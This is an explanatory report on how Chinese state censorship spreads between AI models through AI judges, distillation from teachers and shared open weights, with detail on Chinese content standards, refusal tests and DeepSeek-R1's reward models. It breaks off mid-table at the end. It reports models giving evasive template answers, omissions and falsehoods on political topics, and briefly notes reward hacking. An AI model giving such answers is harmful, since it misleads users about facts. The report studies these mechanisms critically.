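# How State Censorship Passes Between AI Models Through Judges, Teachers and Shared Weights

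## How a model learns from a judge or a teacher

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It normally writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked it for the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement. The model wrote nothing between the markers. Its reply contained no history of the movement, only an official statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times", that the Chinese government opposes separatism, and that reunification will come under the leadership of the Communist Party.

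Chinese rules require public AI services to keep their answers within politically approved limits, and developers train their models to comply. Developers in China and abroad use these models to write training material for other models and to grade other models' answers. They also use them as the starting point for new products. How a model such as DeepSeek's R1 affects a second model that learns from its answers, or that it grades, depends on how training works.

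### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

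Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good replies and continues the same next-token training on them. The model learns the question-and-answer format and whatever else the replies have in common. If every reply about Taiwan contains the same stock statement, the model becomes likely to answer any question about Taiwan with that statement.

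Fine-tuning during post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. The model isn't neutral before that either, because its pretraining text already has its own slant and gaps. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes the common belief that post-training is a removable filter on top of a neutral model. Some models do have separate filter programs around them, as in the official DeepSeek app, but R1's censorship is also partly in its weights.

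### Teachers and students

Human writers used to supply the example answers. Strong models now write most of them because, as Lambert explains, their answers are better than most people can produce at scale. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate them is the student. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into six smaller models using about 800,000 samples. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama.

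In the simplest version the student receives only the teacher's text. Take a prompt s and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens u₁, u₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | s, u₁ … uⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum is large when the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's wording. It has no term for truth, so training pushes the student to reproduce an evasive sentence about Tiananmen Square just as it would a correct line of algebra.

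A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities, and not just its finished text, can train the student to match them. At each position, the student minimises −Σₖ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) and p(k) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities that the next token is k. The student then also learns how likely the teacher was to write tokens that don't appear in its text.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates each token, commonly by log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. The rating is positive when the teacher's probability is higher, and training then makes that token more likely. The teacher works much like a judge here, because the student learns its preferences without receiving any text it wrote.

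### Judges and rewards

A judge is a model that scores or compares answers to train, filter or evaluate another model. Its main use in training is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a correct answer to copy. The model being trained generates several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

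The scores originally came from people. Raters compared two answers and chose the better one, and the developer used their choices to train a reward model, a judge that gives each answer a number that reinforcement learning then tries to raise. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's number and σ is a function that maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. Training raises r for the answers raters chose. Only the choice is recorded, so picking an answer because it is accurate has the same effect on training as picking it because it is politically safe.

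AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model, mainly to save money. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more and one AI comparison less than a cent. The earliest large, documented case is Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic. A model receives two answers and a written principle, such as one about avoiding violence, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Those choices become the training data. The principles are ordinary text, so the method would work equally well with a principle about national unity.

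Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. The bias is the main concern for censorship, because a single judge model tends to repeat its slant in every comparison. A hundred raters from different places will disagree about Taiwan, so some of their slant cancels out.

Chinese models already serve as judges on subjects far from politics. *Think with Extra-Image* (2026) describes the training of a system that marks out farmland in images, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the judge. Qwen3-32B checks whether the reasoning in each response follows the question, matches the final answer and reads coherently. It is instructed to output only its verdict, which becomes a yes-or-no reward. Training combines this with separate rewards for the answer and its format. A judge's political preference has almost no chance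 to affect the reward when the questions are about farmland, but it would have many chances if the same set-up were used with prompts about history or the news.

### Open weights

Open weights are model files that anyone can download, run and modify. R1 and many Qwen models have them. They appeal to other developers because starting from a finished model lets them skip pretraining. According to DeepSeek figures reported by Lambert, pretraining the model underneath R1 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, while R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, fine-tuned its Composer 2.5 model from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot.

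### What censorship looks like in an answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. The distinction between hard and soft censorship comes from Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*.

Hard censorship is a refusal, an error message or a canned denial in place of an answer. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologized and said it could not answer. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and canned denials come from filters around the model, and that refusals with more varied wording come from the model's own training. A student model can learn from both kinds, because a developer who collects answers through a company's online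 service also collects the filter's messages unless someone removes them.

In soft censorship, a model answers but leaves out, plays down or falsifies key facts, or repeats the official line. When Pan and Xu asked Chinese models about internet censorship, one answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

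Researchers disagree about whether false answers count as censorship. Noels and colleagues don't count invented facts about obscure people, because language models often produce them and a provider is unlikely to train for them on purpose. Pan and Xu count completely wrong answers because, whatever their cause, they keep the correct information from the user. Since models often invent facts, a single false answer proves little, but a pattern of them on forbidden subjects and not on comparable permitted ones is better evidence of censorship.

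A template answer is a stock passage that praises or restates official Chinese positions instead of answering the question. R1's statement on Taiwan is an example. Template answers count as soft censorship because they aren't presented as refusals, although anyone who has seen the formula before will recognise it.

Other soft answers are much harder to spot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, give the example of a model that describes the "Tank Man" photograph, which shows a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, as a military parade. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but the parade description gives no such warning. A program that searches for refusal wording will also pass it as a normal answer.

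### Political refusals and safety refusals

All the major models refuse some requests. American and Chinese models alike will decline to give instructions for building a bomb. Naseh and colleagues call these shared refusals global censorship. They call it local censorship when one model withholds an answer that a set of reference models gives. R1's statement on Taiwan is local in this sense.

A model may refuse a question about a politically sensitive topic for reasons other than politics. Naseh and colleagues examined a public collection of 1,156 prompts about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that an OpenAI model refused most of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and just happened to have a Chinese setting. To isolate the political refusals, the researchers had to discard every prompt that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe. All three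 models were American, so "global" here means only "shared with American developers".

Company policies show a similar division. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares the rules that nine AI developers set for the use of their models. Every company prohibits harassment and violations of privacy. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the sample, have rules against "disrupting social order", a heading that includes subverting state authority. The comparison shows which prohibitions follow from one state's demands, but these are rules for users and do not measure what a model will say.

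Changing only the country in a request is a more direct way to separate general caution from adherence to a particular state's rules. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same political request set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. A model that is merely cautious should treat all three versions alike, so a difference suggests that it follows a particular state's rules.

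Most developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb, but few outside China would choose to add a refusal to discuss Tiananmen. Both refusals pass from one developer's model to another's by the same mechanisms, and they can have exactly the same wording in a training file.

### Three routes to a second model

Censorship can reach a second model through a judge that rewards compliant answers, a teacher that writes them, or starting weights that already contain the behaviour. The second model's developer can inspect different things in each case.

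With a judge, the developer sees the answers of the model in training and their scores, but usually not the reasons for the scores. In the farmland case, the instructions forbid any explanation. A low score for a frank answer about Tiananmen therefore looks the same in the records as a low score for a clumsy one. The developer also never sees how the judge would have answered, so there is no suspicious text to find. However, the prompts limit the exposure, because a judge can only reward political compliance where the answers touch on politics.

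When a student model learns from a teacher's finished answers, people can read all of the training text. Refusals and template answers repeat their wording, so a simple search will find many of them. Omissions are harder to find because they leave no phrase to search for. A reader has to know that the Great Firewall belongs in a paragraph on internet policy to notice that it is missing, and 800,000 samples are too many for anyone to check this way.

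A developer who starts from another company's weights can test how the model behaves, but the example answers and rewards that produced the behaviour normally stay with the first company, as do its filters. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the serving system applies only to the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. The second developer's model does not have to learn the censorship, because it is there before training begins. Whether that training removes it is an open question. A company building a coding assistant has little reason to ask its model about Taiwan, so it may never find out whether the model is still censored.

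The routes can also overlap, which makes a censored answer hard to trace. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for six distilled models. Four of them started from a Qwen model, so a refusal in one of those could come from either R1 or Qwen. A refusal in the other two is easier to attribute to R1, because they started from Llama, which an American company made.

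## What Chinese rules require of data, annotators and answers

R1's stock statement on Taiwan fits a legal duty that applies to public chatbots in mainland China. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a research institute in Bratislava, summarises the central duties in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Providers must "uphold core socialist values", and their models must not generate content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity.

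Terms that broad give a developer little to train on. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned them into procedures and pass marks in a technical document numbered TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard of the same title (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the final text in May 2026.

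### What counts as a political risk

Nearly every control in GB/T 45654 refers to a list of 31 risks in its first appendix. Eight of them come under the heading of violating socialist core values. In plain words, they are:

- calling for the overthrow of the state or the socialist system
- endangering national security or national interests, or damaging the country's image
- encouraging separatism, or undermining national unity or social stability
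- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The other 23 cover discrimination (nine), business offences such as copyright infringement (five), harm to other people's rights (seven) and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine (two). Much of this would fit an American company's usage policy. The first three items on the list are the plainly political ones, and damage to the country's image is probably the broadest, because the list has no exception for true statements. The appendix names no event, person or place, so each company has to decide whether a question about Tiananmen Square falls under social stability, the national image or neither.

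### Screening the training data

Before collecting any data, a developer must take a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, and check it for the first 29 risks. If more than 5% of the content contains one, the developer may not collect from that source. The developer must sample the data again after collection, with the same limit. A newspaper archive is therefore excluded entirely if 6% of its articles break the rules. Developers who use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must also combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion.

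The developer then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models (programs that sort text or images into categories) and manual checks. People then check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad items. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. The percentages are the same as in 2024, but text, images, audio and video are now sampled separately. TC260-003 also barred developers from training on information that Chinese cybersecurity rules block, but the 2025 standard doesn't include that clause.

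A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers training data in more detail and directly addresses AI-generated data. A developer who collects another AI service's output for fine-tuning must record the provider, version, date and an identifier for the data. The developer must also check such text for invented facts and remove known risks from all fine-tuning data. An optional check for content that conflicts with human values or ethics explicitly includes distillation data.

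The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, required developers to pay particular attention to risky content in AI-generated data and to record what they found. The final standard, GB/T 45652, is looser on this point, but a Chinese company that follows it and uses an American model as a teacher should still remove the teacher's frank political answers before training the student on them. The standard offers no equivalent protection to a foreign company that trains on the answers of a Chinese model whose own training data was filtered this way.

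### The people who write and grade answers

The Chinese standards use "annotation" for most of the human work in post-training, including writing example answers and rating a model's answers. GB/T 45654 divides it into functional annotation, which teaches the model to do tasks, and safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely to risky prompts. The details are in a second companion standard, GB/T 45674, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025). CSET has translated only the 2024 drafts of the two companion standards, and the final Chinese texts differ from them in several places.

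Annotators must complete training and pass an exam before they start. The exam covers relevant laws, the annotation rules, the tools and recognising risky content. Anyone who fails a later retest may not annotate, at least for a time. GB/T 45674 sets out four roles. Some people write or rate answers, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements and supervisors monitor the process. No one may review their own work.

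Arbitrators matter for censorship because they settle disagreements that would otherwise cancel out some of the raters' slant. When raters disagree about Taiwan, for example, an arbitrator decides which rating stands, discards the item or sends it back. Raters and arbitrators have also all passed an exam on the same rules. The resulting data should therefore be far more uniform than the noisy human feedback that Lambert describes.

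When a prompt contains a risk, the rules must enable annotators to write an answer that avoids the risk and is "positively guiding" (正向引导性). The 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, called only for safe and reasonable answers, at least in CSET's translation. The final standard illustrates safety annotation with a request for help downloading pirated software. The sample answer is a refusal that cites Chinese copyright law and recommends buying the software or finding a free legal alternative. Another example explains why nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. None of the examples is political, so the standard does not show what a positively guiding answer about Taiwan looks like, though R1's statement would fit the wording.

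Annotators score or rank several answers to the same prompt, and the preferred answer to a risky prompt must not contain any risk. According to the standard, developers use the rejected answers in reinforcement learning to make similar ones less likely. Developers also usually train reward models on such comparisons.

GB/T 45674 recommends that annotated data include at least 200 safety items for each main risk, and that safety items make up at least 3% of the total. The draft had recommended 30% for fine-tuning data. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples for its distilled models, and 3% of a dataset that size would be 24,000 items. At least one reviewer must approve each safety item, and the developer must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail the checks. The rule for functional data is stricter, and any illegal or unhealthy content found in a spot check voids the batch.

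Developers may use AI to help with annotation, but any tool based on a generative AI service must comply with the laws and regulations on such services. An AI judge that labels training data in China therefore comes under the same content rules as a public chatbot, although the standard does not explicitly require the judge itself to be registered. The draft included a preference for annotation platforms made in China, which the final text dropped.

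### Keywords and test questions

Next, the company must build a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and update it at least weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses what the other 7,500 cover. The lists are not public, but CEIAS thinks they most likely include Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the names of top leaders.

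Developers use keywords to filter training data and to check what users type. The 2024 document required measures such as suspending a user after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the company set the number. A new section requires models that run on a phone or another device to have a keyword check on the device itself, which updates when the device is online.

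GB/T 45654 sets minimums for three banks of test questions, one for the content of answers and two for refusals. The minimums, given below, match those of 2024.

| Test | Size of bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500, covering the 17 core-values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
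| Questions the model must not refuse | 500, covering 13 topics | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 13 topics that a model must discuss when asked include China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as harmless subjects such as geography and customs. For questions outside the test banks, the general rule is that a model must refuse those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer the rest.

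The developer of a model for a specialised field can leave out topics the model does not deal with, but then has to move them into the bank of questions the model must refuse. A coding assistant could therefore pass by refusing every question about Chinese history, including questions about the dates of the Ming dynasty.

Developers have to build the censorship into the model itself because the 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. An outside filter that deletes bad answers cannot help a model pass. The standard suggests fine-tuning the model on safety data and using test questions to improve it before testing it again.

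### A model takes the tests

Suppose a company runs both refusal tests at the minimum size of 300 questions each. To pass both, its model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it is supposed to refuse and at most 15 of the questions it is supposed to answer.

The company's first version refuses anything that sounds political. It passes the first test by refusing 297 questions (99%), but fails the second by refusing 45 (15%), including ordinary questions about the constitution and the country's ethnic groups. The company then makes the model less cautious overall. Refusals in the second test fall to 12 (4%), which is low enough to pass, but refusals in the first fall to 279 (93%), six short of the pass mark. A third version learns to tell the two kinds of question apart and passes both tests, refusing 288 questions in the first (96%) and 12 in the second (4%).

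The model must also pass the content test, but it could do so while giving forbidden answers to political questions. The test's bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the three plainly political risks, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 75 of these 150 questions. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 75 would still score 92.5% if it made no other mistakes. The first refusal test would be much harder for such a model to pass, because the same three risks take up at least 60 of its 500 questions, or about 36 in a draw of 300. If the model answered all 36, its refusal rate could not exceed 88%, which is too low to pass.

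### From refusals to approved answers

The third version answers 33 questions that the first version refused, and the developer has to decide how it answers them. If one asks about China's policy towards its ethnic minorities, refusing uses up one of the 15 refusals the model is allowed. A frank answer about the detention of Uyghurs does not count as a refusal, but a grader could mark it as damaging to the country's image, which would make it a bad answer to train on and a failure in the content test. An answer about ethnic unity and rising incomes avoids both problems, so it is the safest choice for the developer.

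The cap on wrongful refusals thus gives developers a reason to replace hard censorship with soft censorship. The scoring does not penalise the approved answer for omissions. GB/T 45654 requires developers to improve accuracy, but it describes accuracy as agreement with common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception" and sets no pass mark. GB/T 45674 requires reviewers to check facts, including historical ones, but a paragraph can omit the detention camps and still contain no false statements.

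This is an inference from the scoring, since the standard contains no instruction to give the official line. The 2024 document came closer to one, with a clause on guiding models towards "positive" content. The main standard no longer has that clause, but the annotation standard has a similar phrase about positively guiding answers.

The pressure also has limits. CEIAS points out that the questions behind the 5% cap are not public and that the companies most likely write them. A company can fill its bank of these questions with easy ones about festivals and rivers, as long as each required topic has 20 questions, and its model can still refuse harmless questions close to a sensitive subject. The cap has no effect on questions in the company's must-refuse bank. The standard also does not define a refusal, so it is unclear whether a template answer like R1's would count.

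### Legal force

The Interim Measures are binding. GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, as the T in its number indicates, so companies can choose whether to follow it. In practice it is hard to ignore, because public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people must file with the regulator. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation for these services. CEIAS calls the standards "not merely advisory" for this reason.

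The link was more explicit in 2024. TC260-003 directed companies to assess themselves against its requirements when they filed, and to submit a report on the assessment. If a company did the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal part had to sign the report. A company could report that it met the requirements only partially, with reasons and a plan to fix the problem. The 2025 standard has no chapter on the report.

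It also moved many of the numbers that were in the main text in 2024 to an appendix "for reference". The only pass marks left in the main text are the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The appendix now has the marks for training-data samples (96% and 98%) and for refusals (95% and 5%), along with the minimum sizes of the keyword library and the question banks. The list of 31 risks, which used to be a normative (binding) appendix, is now for reference too. These changes may loosen the rules only slightly in practice, because the appendix is written as a checklist and officials who review filings have little reason to use a different one. Under that checklist, a model that misses one of the marks for refusals gets the result "non-compliant" for its outputs.

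It is uncertain whether companies follow all of these rules. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models. An earlier overview by CSET (2025) raised the same doubt and criticised the standards committee for withholding full texts for months. In December 2025, seven weeks after the two companion standards took effect, CSET had not found a public copy of either final version.

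The tests are also weaker than their pass marks suggest. Companies can write their own questions, and the standard does not require them to keep training questions separate from assessment questions. Luck can also play a small part. A model that refuses 93% of a 500-question bank will still refuse the required 285 of 300 questions in about one random draw in forty, and the standard does not limit repeated draws. A pass therefore shows that a company prepared its model for the tests, but measured refusal rates are better evidence of how the model treats new questions.

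### Registered services, and services built on them

A company that offers its own model to the public must file the service, and the national regulator publishes a list of filed services. An application that directly calls a model already on the list, for example through a programming interface, only has to register with the local internet office. According to the Chinese lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, generative AI products also need a separate filing for their algorithms.

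By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 services and 224 applications were added in September and October. Cui (2025) reports that filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the list.

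The rule for services built on another company's model has changed. TC260-003 required providers using a third party's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to choose one that had gone through filing. GB/T 45654 has no such requirement and only recommends that a service with a user interface disclose which foundation model it uses.

However, the simpler local procedure is still only for apps that use filed models. An app that calls DeepSeek's filed model qualifies, but one that calls an unfiled American model does not. The regulator does not explain in its notice what the second app's developer should do. Presumably the developer would have to file the app as a new service, and the model's answers would then have to pass the tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China also requires every live app to display the name and the filing or registration number of the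 model it uses. The 2025 standard no longer forbids building on an unfiled model, but the registration system still makes a filed one the easier choice. An app that calls a filed model also inherits whatever that model learned in order to pass the tests.

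## How content rules become training rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the model writes, so it cannot directly use a rule against undermining national unity. To get that number, developers use annotators or another model to label example answers as safe or unsafe, then train a reward model to predict the labels.

### From a rule to a score

Suppose a company decides that criticism of Chinese policy in Xinjiang is a risk to social stability. Its annotators read thousands of answers on many subjects and mark the critical ones about Xinjiang as unsafe, along with bomb-making instructions and leaked phone numbers. The reward model, typically a language model with one extra output, gives each answer a score s, which estimates the probability that an annotator would mark it safe. Training minimises −log s for answers labelled safe and −log(1 − s) for answers labelled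 unsafe.

The reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen. It gives similar scores to similar text, so if annotators reject essays about the camps in Xinjiang, an essay about a jailed Uyghur academic will probably score badly too. A few thousand labels can turn a vague rule into a precise score for any answer, but that score can be wrong. If annotators rejected nearly every answer that mentioned Xinjiang, the reward model may penalise the word itself, even in a recipe for Xinjiang lamb skewers.

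### How far a reward moves a model

If training did nothing except raise the score, the model could drift into any strange text that the judge happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises:

average r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the judge's score. p₀ and p are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model assign to y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the two models' probabilities become more different. The developer chooses β, the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, and the judge's score dominates when β is small.

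A standard result gives the best possible solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its earlier probability times exp(reward/β). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r − β log(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer to the prompt. Solving for p gives the formula.

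In a simplified example, a question about Taiwan has only two possible answers, one compliant and one candid. The starting model gives the compliant answer 5% of the time and the candid answer 95%. The judge scores the compliant answer 1 and the candid answer 0, and β is 0.2.

- Compliant: 0.05 × exp(1/0.2) = 0.05 × 148.4 = 7.42
- Candid: 0.95 × exp(0/0.2) = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

The compliant answer's new probability is 7.42 / (7.42 + 0.95), or about 89%. The result depends heavily on β and on where the model starts:

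| β | Compliant answer starts at 5% | Compliant answer starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 69% |

As the right-hand column shows, a judge can only reward answers that the model already sometimes writes. A model trained outside China will rarely produce the official formula about Taiwan's sacred territory by chance, but it will quite often write a bland paragraph that leaves something out. A censored judge should therefore pass on soft censorship more easily than template answers, whereas a teacher can supply any wording.

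The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training stops earlier. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a β of 0.001 for R1's reinforcement learning. With a reward gap of 1, the formula would multiply the odds by exp(1000), which no training run comes close to. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, which supplies p₀, with the latest version of R1 every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1 close to its starting point for long.

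In each training step, R1 wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer is compliant and scores 1 while the other 15 score 0, the compliant one gets +3.87 and each candid one gets −0.26. Training then makes the compliant answer more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 get the same score, nothing changes. If the model starts out giving compliant answers 5% of the time, about 56% of groups contain at least one, compared with about one group in 625 if it starts at 0.01%.

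### The same preference in pairs and filters

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, rests on the same formula. Rearranged, the formula expresses the difference between two rewards through the probabilities p and p₀, so the developer can minimise this quantity for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B:

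−log σ(β log[p(A)/p₀(A)] − β log[p(B)/p₀(B)])

A judge that picks the compliant answer in 73% of comparisons corresponds to a reward gap of 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73. With β at 0.2, the compliant answer's probability again ends up at 89%. If a panel of disagreeing raters picks that answer only 60% of the time, the probability ends up at 29%, and an even split leaves it at 5%. If a judge always picks the compliant answer, the probability keeps rising for as long as training continues. This is why the consistency of AI judges matters so much. The Chinese annotation standard has a similar effect, because under it a candid answer that counts as risky can only be the rejected one.

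Filtering is a cruder method. The developer generates many answers, has a judge score them, deletes the low scorers and fine-tunes on the rest. Of 1,000 answers to the Taiwan question, 50 would be compliant and 950 candid. If the filter removes nine in ten candid answers and keeps all the compliant ones, 95 candid answers remain and the compliant share rises from 5% to 34%. DeepSeek used filtering for R1's roughly 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only correct answers. For some of them, its V3 model judged correctness by comparing the answer with a reference. This is not political when the questions are about mathematics, but if a developer did the same with history questions, the finished dataset would show no sign of the answers the judge had removed.

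### Prompts the judge never sees

The formula applies to each prompt separately. A reward for an answer about Taiwan changes the balance between answers to that prompt, and the formula for that prompt contains no term for a question about Tibet. The farmland judge therefore cannot directly pass on a political position.

Indirect effects are possible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes evasive answers about Taiwan more likely will probably also affect answers about Tibet, and perhaps about separatist movements in other countries. Developers cannot predict from the formula how far this spreads, so they have to measure it on questions they kept out of training.

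### DeepSeek's reward models

DeepSeek built two reward models for R1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to "predefined safety guidelines". These guidelines could include Chinese rules on political content, but the account of this model gives no further detail about them and does not mention politics.

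The safety model scored R1's reasoning as well as its answer, so leaving the reasoning blank was less likely to be penalized than going through the history of Taiwan before suppressing it. This might explain why R1 left its reasoning blank in the example from Naseh and colleagues. The fine-tuning data could also explain it. Before the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 200,000 non-reasoning samples, some of them from V3's training data, and left out the reasoning for simple queries such as greetings. If V3's data contained stock political answers with no reasoning, R1 could have copied them.

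DeepSeek also used the reward models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier round, 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions, many of them about mathematics or code. The pool contained 12,000 questions about harmlessness. This much training is enough to shift behaviour, but it is weak evidence that R1's censorship came from the rewards rather than the example answers.

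The helpfulness model may matter as much for politics. DeepSeek took the model's 66,000 training pairs from V3's judgements. V3 first wrote its own answer to each prompt, then compared the two candidates with it and had to correct any inaccurate information. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, varied the order of the answers and kept only pairs with a clear difference. This reduces noise and any preference for whichever answer comes first, but it doesn't correct a slant that V3 repeats all four times. If V3's own answer to a question about Taiwan is the official statement, a candid answer will look inaccurate by comparison. The number of political prompts is unknown.

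*DeepSeek-R1* prints 11 safety standards, but they belong to a filter around DeepSeek's official service, and DeepSeek does not link them to the labels that trained the safety reward model. The filter compares each user's query with a keyword list and sends suspicious exchanges to V3, which checks the answer against the standards. The service then decides whether to retract the answer. One standard, headed "Local Policies", requires answers to comply with relevant local policies, laws and regulations. Another forbids teaching users to get around network restrictions or reach restricted information, which would cover advice on bypassing the Great Firewall. A third forbids content that creates extreme social division. None mentions the Communist Party, Taiwan or Tiananmen, so for a service in mainland China, the state's content rules would most obviously apply through the clause on local policies.

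DeepSeek's own safety test would not detect political censorship either, because its 1,120 questions cover only discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics. R1 refused 5.6% of the questions with the filter off and 27.3% with it on, so most of the refusals with the filter on came from the filter and not from R1's weights.

### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba is more explicit about politics. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of classifiers that label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. One of their nine categories of harm, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. An accurate account of the 1989 killings in Beijing does not fall under this definition.

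The effect of a rule against untrue content depends on who decides what is untrue. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, and several Qwen models voted on labels for the samples that had none. The team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled. Even if the written rule is neutral, a Qwen model that has learned the official account of an event could mark an accurate answer as false, and Qwen3Guard would then learn to treat that answer as unsafe.

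The test results suggest that the category includes material other companies' classifiers are not designed to detect. The Qwen Team built a private Chinese-language test of politically sensitive material, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a classifier catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

| Classifier | Political prompts | Political answers |
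|---|---|---|
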